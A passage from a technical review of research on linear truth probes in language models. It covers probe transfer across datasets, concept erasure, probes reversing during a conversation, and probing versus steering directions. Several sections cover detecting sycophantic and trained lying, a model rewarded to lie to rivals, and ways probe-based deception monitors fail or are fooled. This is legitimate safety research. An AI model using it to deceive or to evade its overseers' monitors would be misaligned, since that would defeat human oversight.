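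Most of the probes were nearly perpendicular to one another. Those for the three recall datasets worked on one another's data but transferred poorly to mathematics and biology. The researchers also trained sparse probes, which use only a few of an activation's numbers. Probes for the recall datasets shared more than 30% of these numbers, while most other pairs shared less than 15%. The poor transfer is stronger evidence for separate directions than the sparse probes, which add little because a sparse probe may pick any one of several numbers that carry the same information.

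They then tried to build a probe for each dataset from the other six. A linear probe trained on all six did worse than one trained on the target dataset. A more flexible classifier, which was trained on the same six datasets and chose among 16 small neural networks for each activation, did no better than the six-dataset linear probe, even when they tuned its settings on the target dataset.

Such probes would be of little use for filtering out wrong answers to a new kind of question. With their default threshold, they accepted 52% of the correct answers and 34% of the incorrect ones. A method designed to control errors across several tasks accepted only 9% of the incorrect answers, but it also accepted only 24% of the correct ones.

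Azizian and colleagues suggest that transfer fails because activations from different tasks form separate clusters, but the relation between activations and correctness must also differ between tasks. If the clusters differed only in position, every score on a dataset would shift by the same amount, which would change the best threshold but not the AUROC.

One study concludes that models have several "geometries of truth" that cannot be reconciled, but its six training datasets may be too few to support this. *On the Universal Truthfulness Hyperplane Inside LLMs* (2024) also found that the performance of a probe trained only on TruthfulQA dropped by about 25 percentage points on other datasets. However, probes trained on more than 40 datasets transferred well to new tasks.

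Their labels also concern correctness, so the result provides little evidence about how models represent the truth of statements. If a model has learned that Sydney is the capital of Australia, a perfect probe for what the model represents as true would label that wrong answer true. A probe for correctness has to rely on other signs, such as uncertainty, which could easily vary between tasks. A model may be uncertain about a date that was rare in its training data, but show no such uncertainty after making a calculation error.

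*Generalizable Probes for Detecting Factual Correctness in LLMs* (November 2026) still describes transfer between datasets as challenging and the number of directions as under active research. It balances its training data so that features of the answer alone do not indicate whether the answer is correct.

### What activations add to the model's own answer

A probe for correctness would be most valuable if it could catch errors that the model's output does not reveal. Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues (2026) reported in *Correctness Is a Direction* that a probe could do this. They averaged the difference between a model's activations for correct and incorrect answers over 50 questions to get a direction. They then compared choosing the answer that scored highest along this direction with choosing the answer to which the model gave the highest probability.

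The direction raised Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy from about 46% to 59% on ARC-Challenge, a set of science questions, and from 29% to 80% on TruthfulQA, whose questions invite common misconceptions. The researchers conclude from results on five models that activations contain a lot of information about correctness that the models do not use.

The comparison scored each answer by the average probability of its words, given only the question, which partly reflects how common the phrasing is. If the model were given all the options together and had to pick one, it might choose differently. A direction could therefore beat the comparison just by matching the answer the model would pick from the options.

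The large gain on TruthfulQA may also come partly from how the benchmark's true answers are phrased, because the direction that produced it was derived from other TruthfulQA answers. In the three smallest models, a direction from ARC-Challenge improved accuracy on TruthfulQA by only 5 to 13 points, compared with 38 to 45 points for the direction from TruthfulQA itself. A classifier given only the answers' text would show how much of the gain comes from phrasing.

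Armstrong and colleagues also claim that the directions for correctness on different tasks are mostly nearly perpendicular, and that this explains which directions transfer. Their own results include a counterexample. In Qwen-2.5-1.5B, the directions from ARC-Challenge and from a set of biology questions had an absolute cosine similarity below 0.16, but the ARC direction raised accuracy on the biology questions by 20 points, while the biology direction did not raise it at all. The biology direction was probably noisy because it came from very few examples, and noise alone can make two estimates of the same direction look perpendicular.

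Other studies find that much of the information correctness probes read is also available from the model's output. Carmichael (2026), in *Architecture Determines Observability of Transformers*, found that controlling for the model's confidence in its output removed an average of 60.3% of the probes' signal across 14 models. The amount left depended on the model's architecture and training.

*Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses* (2026) measures how much activations improve a predictor that already uses the output. On multiple-choice questions, adding activations raised the predictor's AUROC by 0.029 for a Qwen model and 0.060 for a Llama model. On a task about whether identifiers exist in a knowledge base, the gains were below 0.005, but the predictor was already almost perfect without activations.

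An experiment with three open-weight models found evidence of a larger gap. It compared how often internal scores and output probabilities ranked a correct answer above an incorrect one. By this measure, the models encoded more factual knowledge than they expressed, with an average relative gap of 40%. In some cases, a model's internal scores ranked the answers to a question perfectly even though the model never produced the correct answer in 1,000 attempts. Activations can therefore contain knowledge that the output lacks, but to show this, a correctness probe has to outperform a good measure of what the model would answer.

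### Five kinds of truth

In February 2026, Ying and colleagues proposed the truthfulness spectrum hypothesis to reconcile the conflicting results. Under this hypothesis, a model's activations contain some truth directions that work in almost every domain, some that work in only one, and many that fall in between.

They tested five kinds of truth:

| Kind | Example |
|---|---|
| Definitional | A triangle is a polygon with three sides and three angles. |
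| Empirical | Humans have 23 pairs of chromosomes. |
| Logical | 99 < 100. |
| Fictional | Peter Pan can fly. |
| Ethical | A description of an action, followed by "This is wrong" or "This is not wrong" |

Gemini 3 Pro wrote the claims and their false versions for every kind of truth except ethical truth. Some false versions add "not", while others change a number or a name, so a probe could not succeed just by detecting negation. The researchers trained logistic regressions on Llama-3.3-70B's activations, averaged over each claim's tokens. Transfer between most kinds of truth was excellent; for example, the probe trained on definitions reached an AUROC of 0.99 on empirical claims.

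The probes failed on two kinds of lie. One was sycophantic lying, in which the model abandons its own answer for the user's. The researchers recorded Llama's answers to multiple-choice questions in science and mathematics, then asked again with a biography of an expert, such as a Stanford physics professor, who favoured a particular answer. Llama switched to the expert's answer 8.5% of the time. For each such lie, they added an honest example with the same question and biography, but with the expert favouring Llama's original answer. Llama agreed with the expert in both, so a probe could not detect the lie from agreement alone.

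*Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) includes a similar safeguard. In 29% of its non-sycophantic examples, the model agrees with a user who is right, so a probe that has learned only to detect agreement misclassifies these as sycophantic.

The probes for the five kinds of truth did not generalize to sycophantic lies, and the probe for sycophantic lies reached an AUROC of only 0.60 on definitions. Format may explain some of this, because the replies in the sycophancy data only name an option, as in "I believe the best answer is (D)", while most of the other claims can be judged true or false without seeing a question.

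The second failure was on expectation-inverted lying, where the context reverses which answer is expected. These cases test whether a probe tracks a statement's literal truth or its honesty in context. Earlier work had shown that when a model is told to deceive, truth probes can track the output the model was told to give.

Ying and colleagues then trained one probe on all the domains together, including both kinds of lie. It worked well in every domain, nearly matching the best probe for each, so a single direction can be used to read out truth across the domains they studied, even though probes trained on some domains fail on others. They also found that the cosine similarity between two probes, adjusted for how the activations vary, predicts almost perfectly how well a probe trained on one domain works on another.

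However, a successful joint probe does not show that the model has a single concept of truth. Suppose statements in one dataset have the activation $(t, 0)$ and those in another have $(0, t)$. A probe trained on the first dataset gives every statement in the second the same score, and vice versa. The direction $(1, 1)$ recovers $t$ perfectly in both datasets, but only because it adds two separate features. In the association example, by contrast, the direction $(1, 0)$ belongs to a feature that both datasets share.

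Testing on a new domain can help to distinguish these cases. If the model stores truth in a third dataset along a third direction, the joint probe will perform at chance there, while a probe for a shared feature will still work. So the success of probes trained on more than 40 datasets is better evidence for a shared feature than good performance on the training domains. The failure of Azizian and colleagues' six-dataset probes is evidence against a shared feature, at least for correctness. Ying and colleagues acknowledge that their general directions may be combinations of specific ones, and warn that a new kind of deception could escape even a broadly trained detector.

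### Erasing truth from activations

Researchers can also use concept erasure to test whether two probes rely on the same information. They remove the information a linear probe could use in one domain, then train new probes to see what they can still read out.

Iterative nullspace projection (INLP) is the procedure behind *Amnesic Probing*, which repeatedly trains a linear probe and removes what it reads. With the probe's weights scaled to a vector $w$ of length 1, each removal is

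$$h \to h - (w \cdot h)\,w.$$

The result is a list of perpendicular directions that could each read the concept.

LEACE, short for least-squares concept erasure, needs only one step. For a concept with two values, let $\delta$ be the difference of means, $\mu$ the average activation and $\Sigma$ the covariance matrix of the activations. LEACE replaces each activation by

$$h - \frac{\delta^\top \Sigma^{-1}(h - \mu)}{\delta^\top \Sigma^{-1}\delta}\,\delta.$$

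Averaging this formula over each group shows that both groups end up with the same mean. In the earlier example of six activations on a plane, where the means were (3, 2) and (1, 1), both become (2, 1.5). When the means are equal, no linear probe can do better than one that gives every activation the same score. Among the linear changes that achieve this, LEACE alters the activations least. A non-linear classifier may still read the concept.

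Ying and colleagues used INLP to look for both general and domain-specific directions. They first trained probes on all domains together and removed five general directions. The first direction's accuracy ranged from 0.85 on logical claims to 1.00 on a test in which a model lies about insider trading. They then removed directions shared by smaller groups of domains and trained a probe on each domain separately. Most of the directions these probes found worked in their own domain but performed near chance in the others.

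A direction that works on only one dataset might also detect a quirk of that dataset, such as the way Gemini rewrites true claims as false ones. The researchers list such biases among the study's limitations. In steering tests, most of these dataset-specific directions made the model slightly better at telling correct from incorrect answers, which suggests that they detect more than quirks.

Erasing one kind of truth with LEACE and retraining the probes for the others revealed directions of intermediate generality. The new probes were still perfect in their own domains, so they did not depend on the erased information. But they now transferred well to some domains and failed completely on others, depending on which kind of truth had been erased. Before the erasure, good transfer between two domains had hidden that each also had directions the other lacked.

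The researchers also fitted a model in which groups of domains share parts of the activation space. It assigned most of the space to parts shared by three to six domains, rather than to parts shared by all domains or specific to one. The fit assumes that a probe's AUROC above chance is the sum of its reliance on each part, which can only be approximate because AUROC cannot exceed 1. The transfer failures after erasure are more direct evidence for partial overlap.

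### How post-training moves sycophantic lying

Developers train a base model to predict text, then turn it into an assistant with further training, called post-training. Ying and colleagues compared the base and chat versions of two Llama and two Qwen2.5 models. Probes transferred better between sycophantic lies and the other kinds of truth in the base models than in the chat models. Post-training apparently moved the models' representations of sycophantic lies away from those of other falsehoods. Both versions got the questions in the same multiple-choice format, so format alone doesn't explain the poor transfer in the chat models.

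The evidence is weaker for Qwen, where the loss of alignment appeared only when the researchers used a much stronger penalty on the probes' weights. Ying and colleagues suggest that the shift may explain why chat models are more sycophantic than base models. For now this is a correlation, because they did not test whether reversing the shift reduces sycophancy.

*LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway* (2026) argues that sycophancy and lying share a circuit (a set of components that work together). The two findings can both be right, since the same components could write their results in different directions. A developer who trains a truth probe on a base model would need to retest it after post-training and include sycophantic lies in the test.

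## How a direction's meaning changes during a conversation

In January 2026, researchers showed that a truth probe can go wrong within a single conversation, even though the model's weights stay the same. With nothing else in the context, a probe on Gemma 3 27B scored correct answers to questions about chakras as more factual than incorrect ones. After a conversation in which the model made unusual claims about chakras, the probe scored the incorrect answers as more factual, although it still worked on unrelated facts.

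### Fitting a direction that survives opposite day

The researchers added each yes-or-no question to the context as a user's message, added each possible answer as the model's reply, and recorded the activation after the answer. They then trained a logistic regression on these activations to tell factual from non-factual answers. They compared the two answers' scores to get a "factuality margin", which is negative when the wrong answer scores higher.

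With no earlier conversation, Gemma answered 99.0% of generic factual questions correctly, so a probe could do well by detecting which answer the model would give. To separate factuality from the model's answer, the researchers wrote a prompt that declares it opposite day and asks for the opposite of every correct answer. Gemma's accuracy fell to 11.8%. A factuality direction fitted without this prompt reversed within a few turns after the prompt was given, and so did a direction for ethics. The researchers therefore fitted the factuality direction both with and without the prompt.

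It is hard for one direction to track factuality both in ordinary conversation and on opposite day. On opposite day, the factual answer is usually the one the model would not give. Factuality is therefore close to the exclusive or of "the model would give this answer" and "it is opposite day", which a linear probe can't compute from those two features alone. A direction that works in both contexts must depend on something else in the activations.

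### What the conversations changed

The researchers then replayed finished conversations to Gemma. One, from earlier work, was about whether the model is conscious. Another, written by a Gemini model, was about chakras, which some Indian traditions describe as centres of energy in the body. The table gives the percentage of questions that Gemma itself answered correctly.

| Questions | Empty context | After the consciousness conversation | After the chakras conversation |
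|---|---|---|---|
| Generic facts | 99.0 | 95.0 | 95.0 |
| The model's identity | 90.0 | 86.7 | 63.3 |
| Consciousness | 86.4 | 36.4 | |
| Chakras | 77.8 | | 0 |

The probe's scores changed similarly: by the end of each conversation, the factuality margin was negative for questions about the conversation's topic but had changed little for generic facts. The reversal appeared in the first layers where factuality was reliably decodable, around layers 24 to 26, and persisted through the later layers. The result is clearer for chakras than for the model's consciousness, because people disagree about which answers about a model's consciousness are factual.

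After the chakras conversation, Gemma's answers and the probe's scores were both wrong but agreed with each other, so a monitor that looks for conflicts between the two would have found none.

Further experiments varied the conversation:

- **Gemma's own replies.** The researchers repeated the user's side of the consciousness conversation and let Gemma write the replies. The scores reversed much as they had with the replayed script, so it made little difference who had written the model's side.
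- **An argument.** In a scripted debate between two copies of a language model about whether they were conscious, the scores switched back and forth with the side Gemma was playing.
- **Stories.** A science-fiction story about a civilisation inside the Sun changed the scores very little. One about a language model becoming conscious changed them more, but much less than the conversations did.
- **A correction.** At the end of the chakras conversation, the researchers added one exchange in which the model criticises its earlier replies. This moved the margin for chakras questions a good part of the way back, but not above zero.

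Larger models changed more. Gemma 3 12B showed somewhat weaker reversals than the 27B model, and the 4B model showed little reliable change, perhaps because it uses context less. Qwen3 14B reproduced the opposite-day reversals for factuality and ethics, but it answered only 52.2% of the consciousness questions correctly even in an empty context, so it could not be tested on the conversations. The evidence for reversal over a long conversation therefore comes from one family of models and a small number of conversations.

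The change also occurs when the probe is fitted without labels. The researchers ran Burns and colleagues' unlabelled method 100 times and kept the 70 runs that classified held-out generic facts with at least 90% accuracy. After a conversation, the resulting directions often did worse than chance on the conversation's topic, and sometimes on generic facts too.

### Reversed and uninformative probes

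The table shows how a fixed probe could have an AUROC of 0.95 on the opening turns of a conversation and 0.2 on later ones. The example uses four true and five false statements, which make 20 true-false pairs. The last row shows an uninformative probe for comparison.

| | Scores of true statements | Scores of false statements | Pairs in the right order | AUROC | AUROC with the sign reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
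| Opening turns | 9, 8, 7, 4 | 5, 3, 2, 1, 0 | 19 | 0.95 | 0.05 |
| Later turns | 6, 5, 2, 1 | 9, 8, 7, 4, 3 | 4 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| Uninformative probe | 9, 6, 3, 2 | 8, 7, 5, 4, 1 | 10 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Reversing the sign of a probe's score turns an AUROC of $a$ into $1 - a$. On the later turns, the reversed probe would order 80% of the pairs correctly, so its direction still carries information about truth. Reversing the uninformative probe would not improve its ordering. Its direction no longer carries that information, although another direction may.

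A researcher would need many more than nine statements to show that the reversal is reliable, because nine scores in random order would give an AUROC of 0.2 or less about one time in ten. Pooling turns can also hide a reversal. Combining the opening and later turns gives an AUROC of 0.61, which looks like a weak probe rather than a good one that changed sign.

To fix the problem, a developer would have to know which topics had reversed, and when. Reversing the probe late in every conversation wouldn't work, because generic facts kept their order in Gemma, and the reversal would make their correct readings wrong.

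Jayabahu (2026), in *The Truth Was Never Gone*, almost perfectly reversed a truth probe's output in a simple game. The prompt contains a secret bit, 0 or 1, which the model should report truthfully to an ally and falsely to a rival. Jayabahu trained Gemma-2-9B with rewards until it answered every rival falsely, then fitted the probe on conversations with allies only. In these, the true bit and the required answer are always the same, so the labels can't determine which of the two the probe has learned. With rivals they are opposites, and the probe's average AUROC for the true bit was 0.006. A probe fitted on both kinds of conversation scored 1.000 on the same activations.

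The second probe could still decode the bit linearly, so the 0.006 did not mean that the model had stopped representing it. But the prompt contains the bit, so this probe may have read a retained copy of the input. It also had about twice as many training examples.

Fitting a new probe for each context can make a direction's meaning appear to change when it hasn't. On 14 variants of a system prompt for Llama-3.1-8B, Jayabahu's refitted probes had AUROCs from 0.080 to 1.000 with rivals, while a single fixed probe stayed between 0.875 and 1.000. On one variant, both probes were perfect with allies, but with rivals the refitted probe scored 0.080 and the fixed probe 0.986. The Gemma conversation experiments used the same direction throughout, so their reversals must come from changes in the activations. Refitting instead tests whether the best direction itself moves. *Seeing the Forest for the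 Trees* (2026) fits a separate probe for agreement at each turn of a discussion and finds that the directions become more similar as the discussion goes on.

### Three explanations

One explanation is that the model's working assumptions changed. A truth probe may measure whether a statement is true given the premises in the context. *Truth-value judgment in language models* (Schouten, Bloem and colleagues, 2024) tested this on Llama 2 and OLMo models. In one example, the premise is that four children are playing in some water, and the researchers apply the probe to the statement that the children are wet. Such premises generally changed the probes' output. Moving a premise's activation along the truth direction also changed the output for the later statement, so the models seem to use the direction in drawing inferences. But irrelevant premises changed the output too, which rational inference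 from assumptions would not explain.

Context can also rotate the direction itself. Adarsh, Maistro and Lioma (2026), in *How Context Shapes Truth*, told four models to support or refute a statement and subtracted the activation before the false completion from the one before the true completion. They did this with and without a relevant passage, then measured the angle between the two differences. The differences were nearly perpendicular in early layers and closest in direction in the middle layers, around layer 15 in Llama-3.1-8B. Passages that contradicted what the model had learned produced larger angles than passages that agreed with it. Some of the angle may come from the passage changing how the model responds to the instruction, since every difference compares an instruction to support with one to refute.

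The Gemma paper favours a second explanation, that the model represents what is true for the character it is playing. The debate is the best evidence for this, because a single set of assumptions shared by the whole conversation would not switch with every speaker. The weak effect of stories is less decisive, because a reader wouldn't adopt the claims of an obvious fiction as working assumptions either.

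Models can represent both what a character believes and what is true. Schouten and colleagues describe an experiment by Zhu and colleagues in which linear probes read both the main character's belief and the actual state of affairs from short stories. But a truth probe's reading need not change when a model plays a character. In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) had Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen 3 8B play historical characters, and compared falsehoods the character would have believed with falsehoods the character would have rejected. Darwin, for example, would have accepted that the luminiferous aether transmits light, but not that the Sun orbits the Earth.

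A system prompt alone made Llama identify as the character every time. The probe then gave higher scores to falsehoods the character would have believed than to those the character would have rejected, but the scores of the believed falsehoods remained outside the range of true statements. In Qwen, the shift in favour of the believed falsehoods was only 0.033, on a scale where the average false statement scores 0 and the average true one scores 1.

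A second probe distinguished believed falsehoods from rejected ones with 95.2% accuracy, and its direction had a cosine similarity of −0.003 with the truth direction. The truth probe's scores are better evidence that the two properties differ. They averaged −1.10 for believed falsehoods and −0.97 for rejected ones, compared with 0.41 for true statements the character would have accepted.

These results do not refute the Gemma experiments, which used a different model and much longer exchanges about the disputed topic. Sturgeon and colleagues set up their characters with descriptions, or with up to 32 questions and answers about the character's life. In the chakras conversation, the model's scripted turns already contained claims about the topic, and having made such claims may matter more than playing a character who believes them.

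A third explanation is that the probe always read something other than factuality, such as whether an answer is consistent with what the model has said or would say now. In an empty context, the two nearly always agree. *Not One Belief* (2026) fits a probe to the model's first answer, freezes it, and tracks its reading after the user's next message. On Qwen2.5-7B, the reading moves with the answer the model keeps.

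The opposite-day prompt rules out the simplest version of this explanation, but adding one context to the training data doesn't guarantee that a direction will work in another. Jayabahu's probe for allies and rivals was also trained on two contexts. When the model had to work out the bit by comparing the lengths of two queues, the probe's AUROC fell to 0.282, while newly fitted probes reached 1.000 in the later layers. Similarly, the Gemma direction may separate facts from openly declared pretence without separating them from claims the model has made in earnest.

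### Evidence that could separate them

To test the third explanation, researchers need cases in which factuality and the other properties a probe might be reading would lead to different scores. *PAIR* (2026) builds such cases for agents whose earlier steps contain an error. Some next steps are consistent with the error, while others contradict the earlier steps and are correct. A probe for consistency should score the consistent steps higher, and a probe for correctness should score the correct ones higher. In the chakras conversation, a researcher could have the model's last reply retract one claim and keep the others. If the probe reads only consistency with the rest of the conversation, it should score the retraction as non-factual.

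Testing whether a direction tracks a character's beliefs requires a second direction that tracks the facts. Researchers could fit a new probe with factual labels on several conversations that changed the model's answers, then test it on a new conversation about another topic. If the new probe classified statements correctly there while the original direction matched the character's claims, the model would be representing the facts separately from the character's beliefs. A failure would be harder to interpret, because the model might still represent the facts in a form the new probe could not detect.

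If the model's working assumptions have really changed, it should also rely on the new ones outside the role, for example when it writes a physiology exam after the chakras conversation. Sturgeon and colleagues ran a related test on models fine-tuned to play historical characters, challenging their statements with "Are you sure? Many experts disagree." The Llama versions defended 64.9% of the true statements that the character would have accepted, but only 14.2% of the falsehoods that the character would have believed. They often withdrew the falsehood while staying in character, which suggests that they were playing a role and that what they would rely on had not changed.

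Asking a model a question to read its state can change that state. *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (2026) raises this objection to an experiment in which researchers asked a model in retrospect about a secret value. It argues that a changed answer may come from the new question rather than from a change in an existing belief. The researchers who ran the Gemma experiments accept that their questions might have had this effect. Reading the activations before asking anything would avoid this effect but leave no answer to score.

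They also recorded the activations after the answer, so they could not test whether the factuality direction had influenced the answer. For a causal test, they used another direction, which predicts from the token before the answer whether the model will say "yes". In an empty context, steering along this direction made "yes" more likely. After the chakras conversation, the same intervention made "no" more likely on questions about chakras, but after the consciousness conversation it had much the same effect as in the empty context.

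## Reading a concept and steering it

Researchers often steer along a direction they trained as a probe, as in the Gemma experiments, but the best direction for reading a concept is often not the best one for changing it. A good probe gives little weight to the parts of an activation that vary for unrelated reasons, even if later layers use those parts.

### The best direction for reading

Suppose that activations with a concept and activations without it vary in the same way around their two averages. Let $\Delta\mu$ be the difference of means and $\Sigma$ the covariance within each group. A probe with weights $w$ separates the groups' average scores by $w \cdot \Delta\mu$, and the scores within each group have the variance $w^\top \Sigma w$. The best weights maximise

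$$\frac{(w \cdot \Delta\mu)^2}{w^\top \Sigma w}.$$

At the maximum, the derivative of the logarithm is zero:

$$\frac{2\,\Delta\mu}{w \cdot \Delta\mu} - \frac{2\,\Sigma w}{w^\top \Sigma w} = 0.$$

So $\Sigma w$ has to point along $\Delta\mu$, which gives the Fisher discriminant:

$$w \propto \Sigma^{-1}\Delta\mu.$$

If the activations in each group follow a normal distribution, no other score has a higher AUROC. The gap between the scores of a random positive and a random negative example then has mean $w \cdot \Delta\mu$ and variance $2\,w^\top \Sigma w$, so

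$$\text{AUROC} = \Phi\!\left(\frac{w \cdot \Delta\mu}{\sqrt{2\,w^\top \Sigma w}}\right),$$

where $\Phi(z)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable is below $z$.

If each activation has two uncorrelated numbers, the means of the two groups differ by (1, 1), and the variances within each group are 9 and 1, then the Fisher discriminant is (1/9, 1), which points in the same direction as (1, 9).

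| Direction | Angle from the difference of means | Gap between average scores | Variance of scores | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 9), Fisher discriminant | 39° | 10 | 90 | 0.77 |
| (3, 7), a compromise | 22° | 10 | 130 | 0.73 |
| (1, 1), difference of means | 0° | 2 | 10 | 0.67 |

The concept shifts both numbers equally, but the probe gives little weight to the first number, which is noisy. Steering along the probe's direction by the same length as the difference of means adds (0.16, 1.41) instead of (1, 1). This has about a sixth of the effect of the difference of means if the later layers use only the first number, and a larger effect if they use only the second. The best steering direction therefore depends on the later layers as well as on how the activations are distributed.

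### Filters and patterns

*On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging* (Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues, 2013) describes the same problem in brain research. It distinguishes a filter, the weights that extract a signal from the measurements, from a pattern, which describes how strongly the signal appears in each measurement. Suppose one sensor records a brain signal plus the heartbeat, and another records only the heartbeat. Subtracting the second from the first recovers the brain signal, so the filter is (1, −1). The pattern is (1, 0), because the second sensor doesn't pick up the brain signal. A surgeon who used the filter instead of the pattern to decide where to operate might therefore choose the wrong place.

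If we treat the two measurements as an activation, adding the pattern raises the signal by 1 and leaves the heartbeat unchanged. Adding the filter also steers the signal, raising it by 2, but has the side effect of lowering the heartbeat by 1.

Multiplying a filter by the covariance of the data gives the corresponding pattern. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (Sadeghi and Becker, 2026) shows that for the Fisher discriminant, this pattern is the difference of means, up to scale. That makes the difference of means a natural candidate for steering. But a pattern only describes how activations vary with a concept, and later layers may respond to only part of that pattern.

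### Between the probe and the difference of means

In November 2026, Sadeghi and Becker reported where between these two directions probing and steering work best. They used the family

$$w_\lambda \propto (\Sigma + \lambda I)^{-1}\Delta\mu,$$

where $I$ is the identity matrix. A small $\lambda$ gives a direction adjusted for the covariance, and a very large one gives the difference of means. (The compromise in the table has $\lambda = 5$, the average of the two variances.) With fewer examples than dimensions, the estimated $\Sigma$ has no inverse, so some positive $\lambda$ is necessary in practice.

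The experiments covered truthfulness and sentiment in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma-3-12B-it. For truthfulness, the measure was how far steering raised the log-probability of the true answer relative to the best false one. For sentiment, it was the log-odds of positive words against negative ones. Stronger steering would make any direction look more effective, so directions were compared at strengths that had the same side effect. This side effect was the average change in the model's next-token probabilities on 200 neutral sentences.

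Probing worked best when $\lambda$ was close to the average variance within the groups, with an AUROC of 0.96 to 0.98, compared with 0.60 to 0.89 for the difference of means. Steering worked best when $\lambda$ was at least ten times the average variance, which brings the direction closer to the difference of means. In Gemma, the difference of means hardly separated true from false answers (AUROC 0.60), but it still steered the model towards the true ones.

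The researchers repeated the comparison at ten layers. The best range for steering lay closer to the difference of means in 59 of the 60 combinations of layer, model and concept, although it overlapped with the best range for probing in four of these. The exception was truthfulness at an early layer of Llama, where the difference of means did not steer it at all.

It is less certain how much the choice matters. For truthfulness, the best probe had 21% to 64% of the steering effect of the difference of means. For sentiment, it steered about as well, and a direction between the two steered 27% to 56% better. Much of this advantage arose because the probe used long extracts from reviews, whereas steering started from their first 24 words and an added phrase. When the probe used the steering prompts instead, the advantage disappeared in Llama and Gemma and shrank in Qwen. The best ranges for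 probing and steering still differed in all six combinations of model and concept.

Most of the pattern follows if a push affects behaviour only through its component along the difference of means. A direction's effect is then its cosine similarity with the difference of means times the strength that the side-effect limit allows. The directions near the best probe had cosine similarities of only 0.25 to 0.46, and the limit allowed pushes along them to be only 1.3 to 1.5 times as strong. This calculation correctly predicted where steering would work best in all six combinations, but underestimated some effects, especially in Gemma.

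### From one model to another

Sadeghi and Becker also transferred directions between the three models, using linear maps fitted to the models' activations on neutral text without concept labels. Because probes and steering vectors are different mathematical objects, they used the source-to-target map for steering vectors and the transpose of the target-to-source map for probes.

The carried probes kept 81% to 91% of the above-chance AUROC of the target model's own probes. The carried differences of means, used as steering vectors, kept 44% to 93% of the steering effect, and in 11 of 12 comparisons they kept less than the probes did. Part of this gap arises because AUROC changes little near its maximum. Measured by the distance between the groups in standard deviations, the probes kept 65% to 79%, which was still more than the steering vectors kept in 9 of the 12 comparisons. The maps also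 fitted the concept texts less well than neutral text, which may have weakened the steering vectors. The results suggest, but do not firmly establish, that the directions for reading these concepts are more similar across the three models than the directions for steering them.

### Steering towards "I don't know"

Steering can also change whether a model answers at all. Sadeghi and Becker asked the models 4,000 factual questions, allowed them to reply "I don't know", and sampled five more answers to each. When none of the answers was correct, they called the first answer uncertain if at most two of the samples repeated it, and confident if at least four did. Their steering vector was the average activation on questions the model never answered correctly minus the average on questions it answered correctly at least once.

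The table shows the rise in abstentions, in percentage points. The random direction had the same side effect on neutral text.

| | Llama | Qwen | Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uncertain errors | 44 | 30 | 18 |
| Confident errors | 5 | 4 | 2 |
| Correct answers | 7 | 3 | 1 |
| Uncertain errors, random direction | 7 | 9 | 1 |

The vector prevented many uncertain errors while losing few correct answers, but it barely affected confident errors. It also didn't help the models recall answers they had missed. Among questions that a model had answered wrongly but got right in at least one sample, the vector corrected 11%, 3% and 3%, compared with 6%, 6% and 9% for the random direction. The vector's effect on abstention is unsurprising, because the models had already declined to answer most of the questions used to define "no correct answer".

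Using a probe to select which questions to steer can limit the loss of correct answers. When the researchers matched the number of correct answers lost, steering only the flagged questions prevented more uncertain errors than steering all questions weakly (29 against 25 points in Llama, 25 against 12 in Qwen and 17 against 15 in Gemma). Flagging questions by the model's uncertainty about the first token of its answer was sometimes better and sometimes worse than using the probe.

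### General and specific truth directions

The choice between general and specific truth directions also depends on whether the goal is reading or steering. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) added the directions they had found by repeatedly training and removing probes to Llama-3.1-8B as it processed 1,024 factual questions. They measured the log-probability of the correct answer minus that of a wrong answer of the same type, such as another person's name. The directions specific to one dataset raised this difference by 0.05 on average, which makes the correct answer only about 5% more likely relative to the wrong one. The general direction lowered the difference by 0.07.

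Ying and colleagues suggest that the general direction is a combination of specific ones, and that only the specific ones affect the model's answers. However, a combination of helpful directions should still help a little, so some part of it must do harm. That part is probably the direction specific to sycophantic lies, which did even more damage than the general one. The test also contained only factual questions, which favours directions from factual datasets. All the directions were probe weights, which Sadeghi and Becker's results suggest are weak for steering. Comparing difference-of-means directions at equal side effects would be a fairer test of whether a general truth direction can steer.

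### How reliable steering is

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared methods for detecting 500 concepts and for steering Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B towards them. In the steering test, the model had to follow an unrelated instruction while working the concept into its reply. A language model gave each reply three ratings from 0 to 2, for including the concept, following the instruction and fluency. The score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings, so it is zero if any rating is zero.

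| Method | Detection AUROC | Steering score, 0 to 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoRA, a form of fine-tuning | not tested | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1, a vector trained to read and steer | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference of means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Sparse autoencoder | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |

The linear probe and the difference of means detected concepts equally well, but the difference of means got more than twice the steering score. Both scored far below prompting. The task suits prompting, because a prompt can name the concept to include. Some of the low scores also reflect how Wu and colleagues chose the directions. In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) selected and labelled sparse autoencoder features with a supervised method and came close to LoRA's performance on the same benchmark, AxBench. AxBench checks for side effects only on instruction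 following and fluency, as *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (2026) points out, so it would miss effects on other behaviours.

An average score can also hide large differences between inputs. *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors* (Tan, Chanin and colleagues, 2024) found that on some inputs, a vector had the opposite of its intended effect. For some concepts, much of the variation between inputs came from spurious biases. Some vectors also stopped working after reasonable changes to the prompt.

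Shafran and Geva (2026), in *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment*, offer an explanation. They measure how strongly a model expresses a concept by the total probability of the tokens associated with it. Let $r$ be 1 for those tokens and 0 for all others, let $p$ be the model's next-token probabilities, and let $Jv$ be the change in the tokens' scores when the activation moves slightly along $v$. The change in the concept's probability is then approximately

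$$\mathrm{Cov}_p(r, Jv) = \sigma_p(Jv)\;\sigma_p(r)\;\mathrm{Corr}_p(r, Jv),$$

where the covariance, standard deviations and correlation weight each token by its probability. The three factors are:

- **Capacity**, $\sigma_p(Jv)$: how much the output changes at all when the activation moves along $v$.
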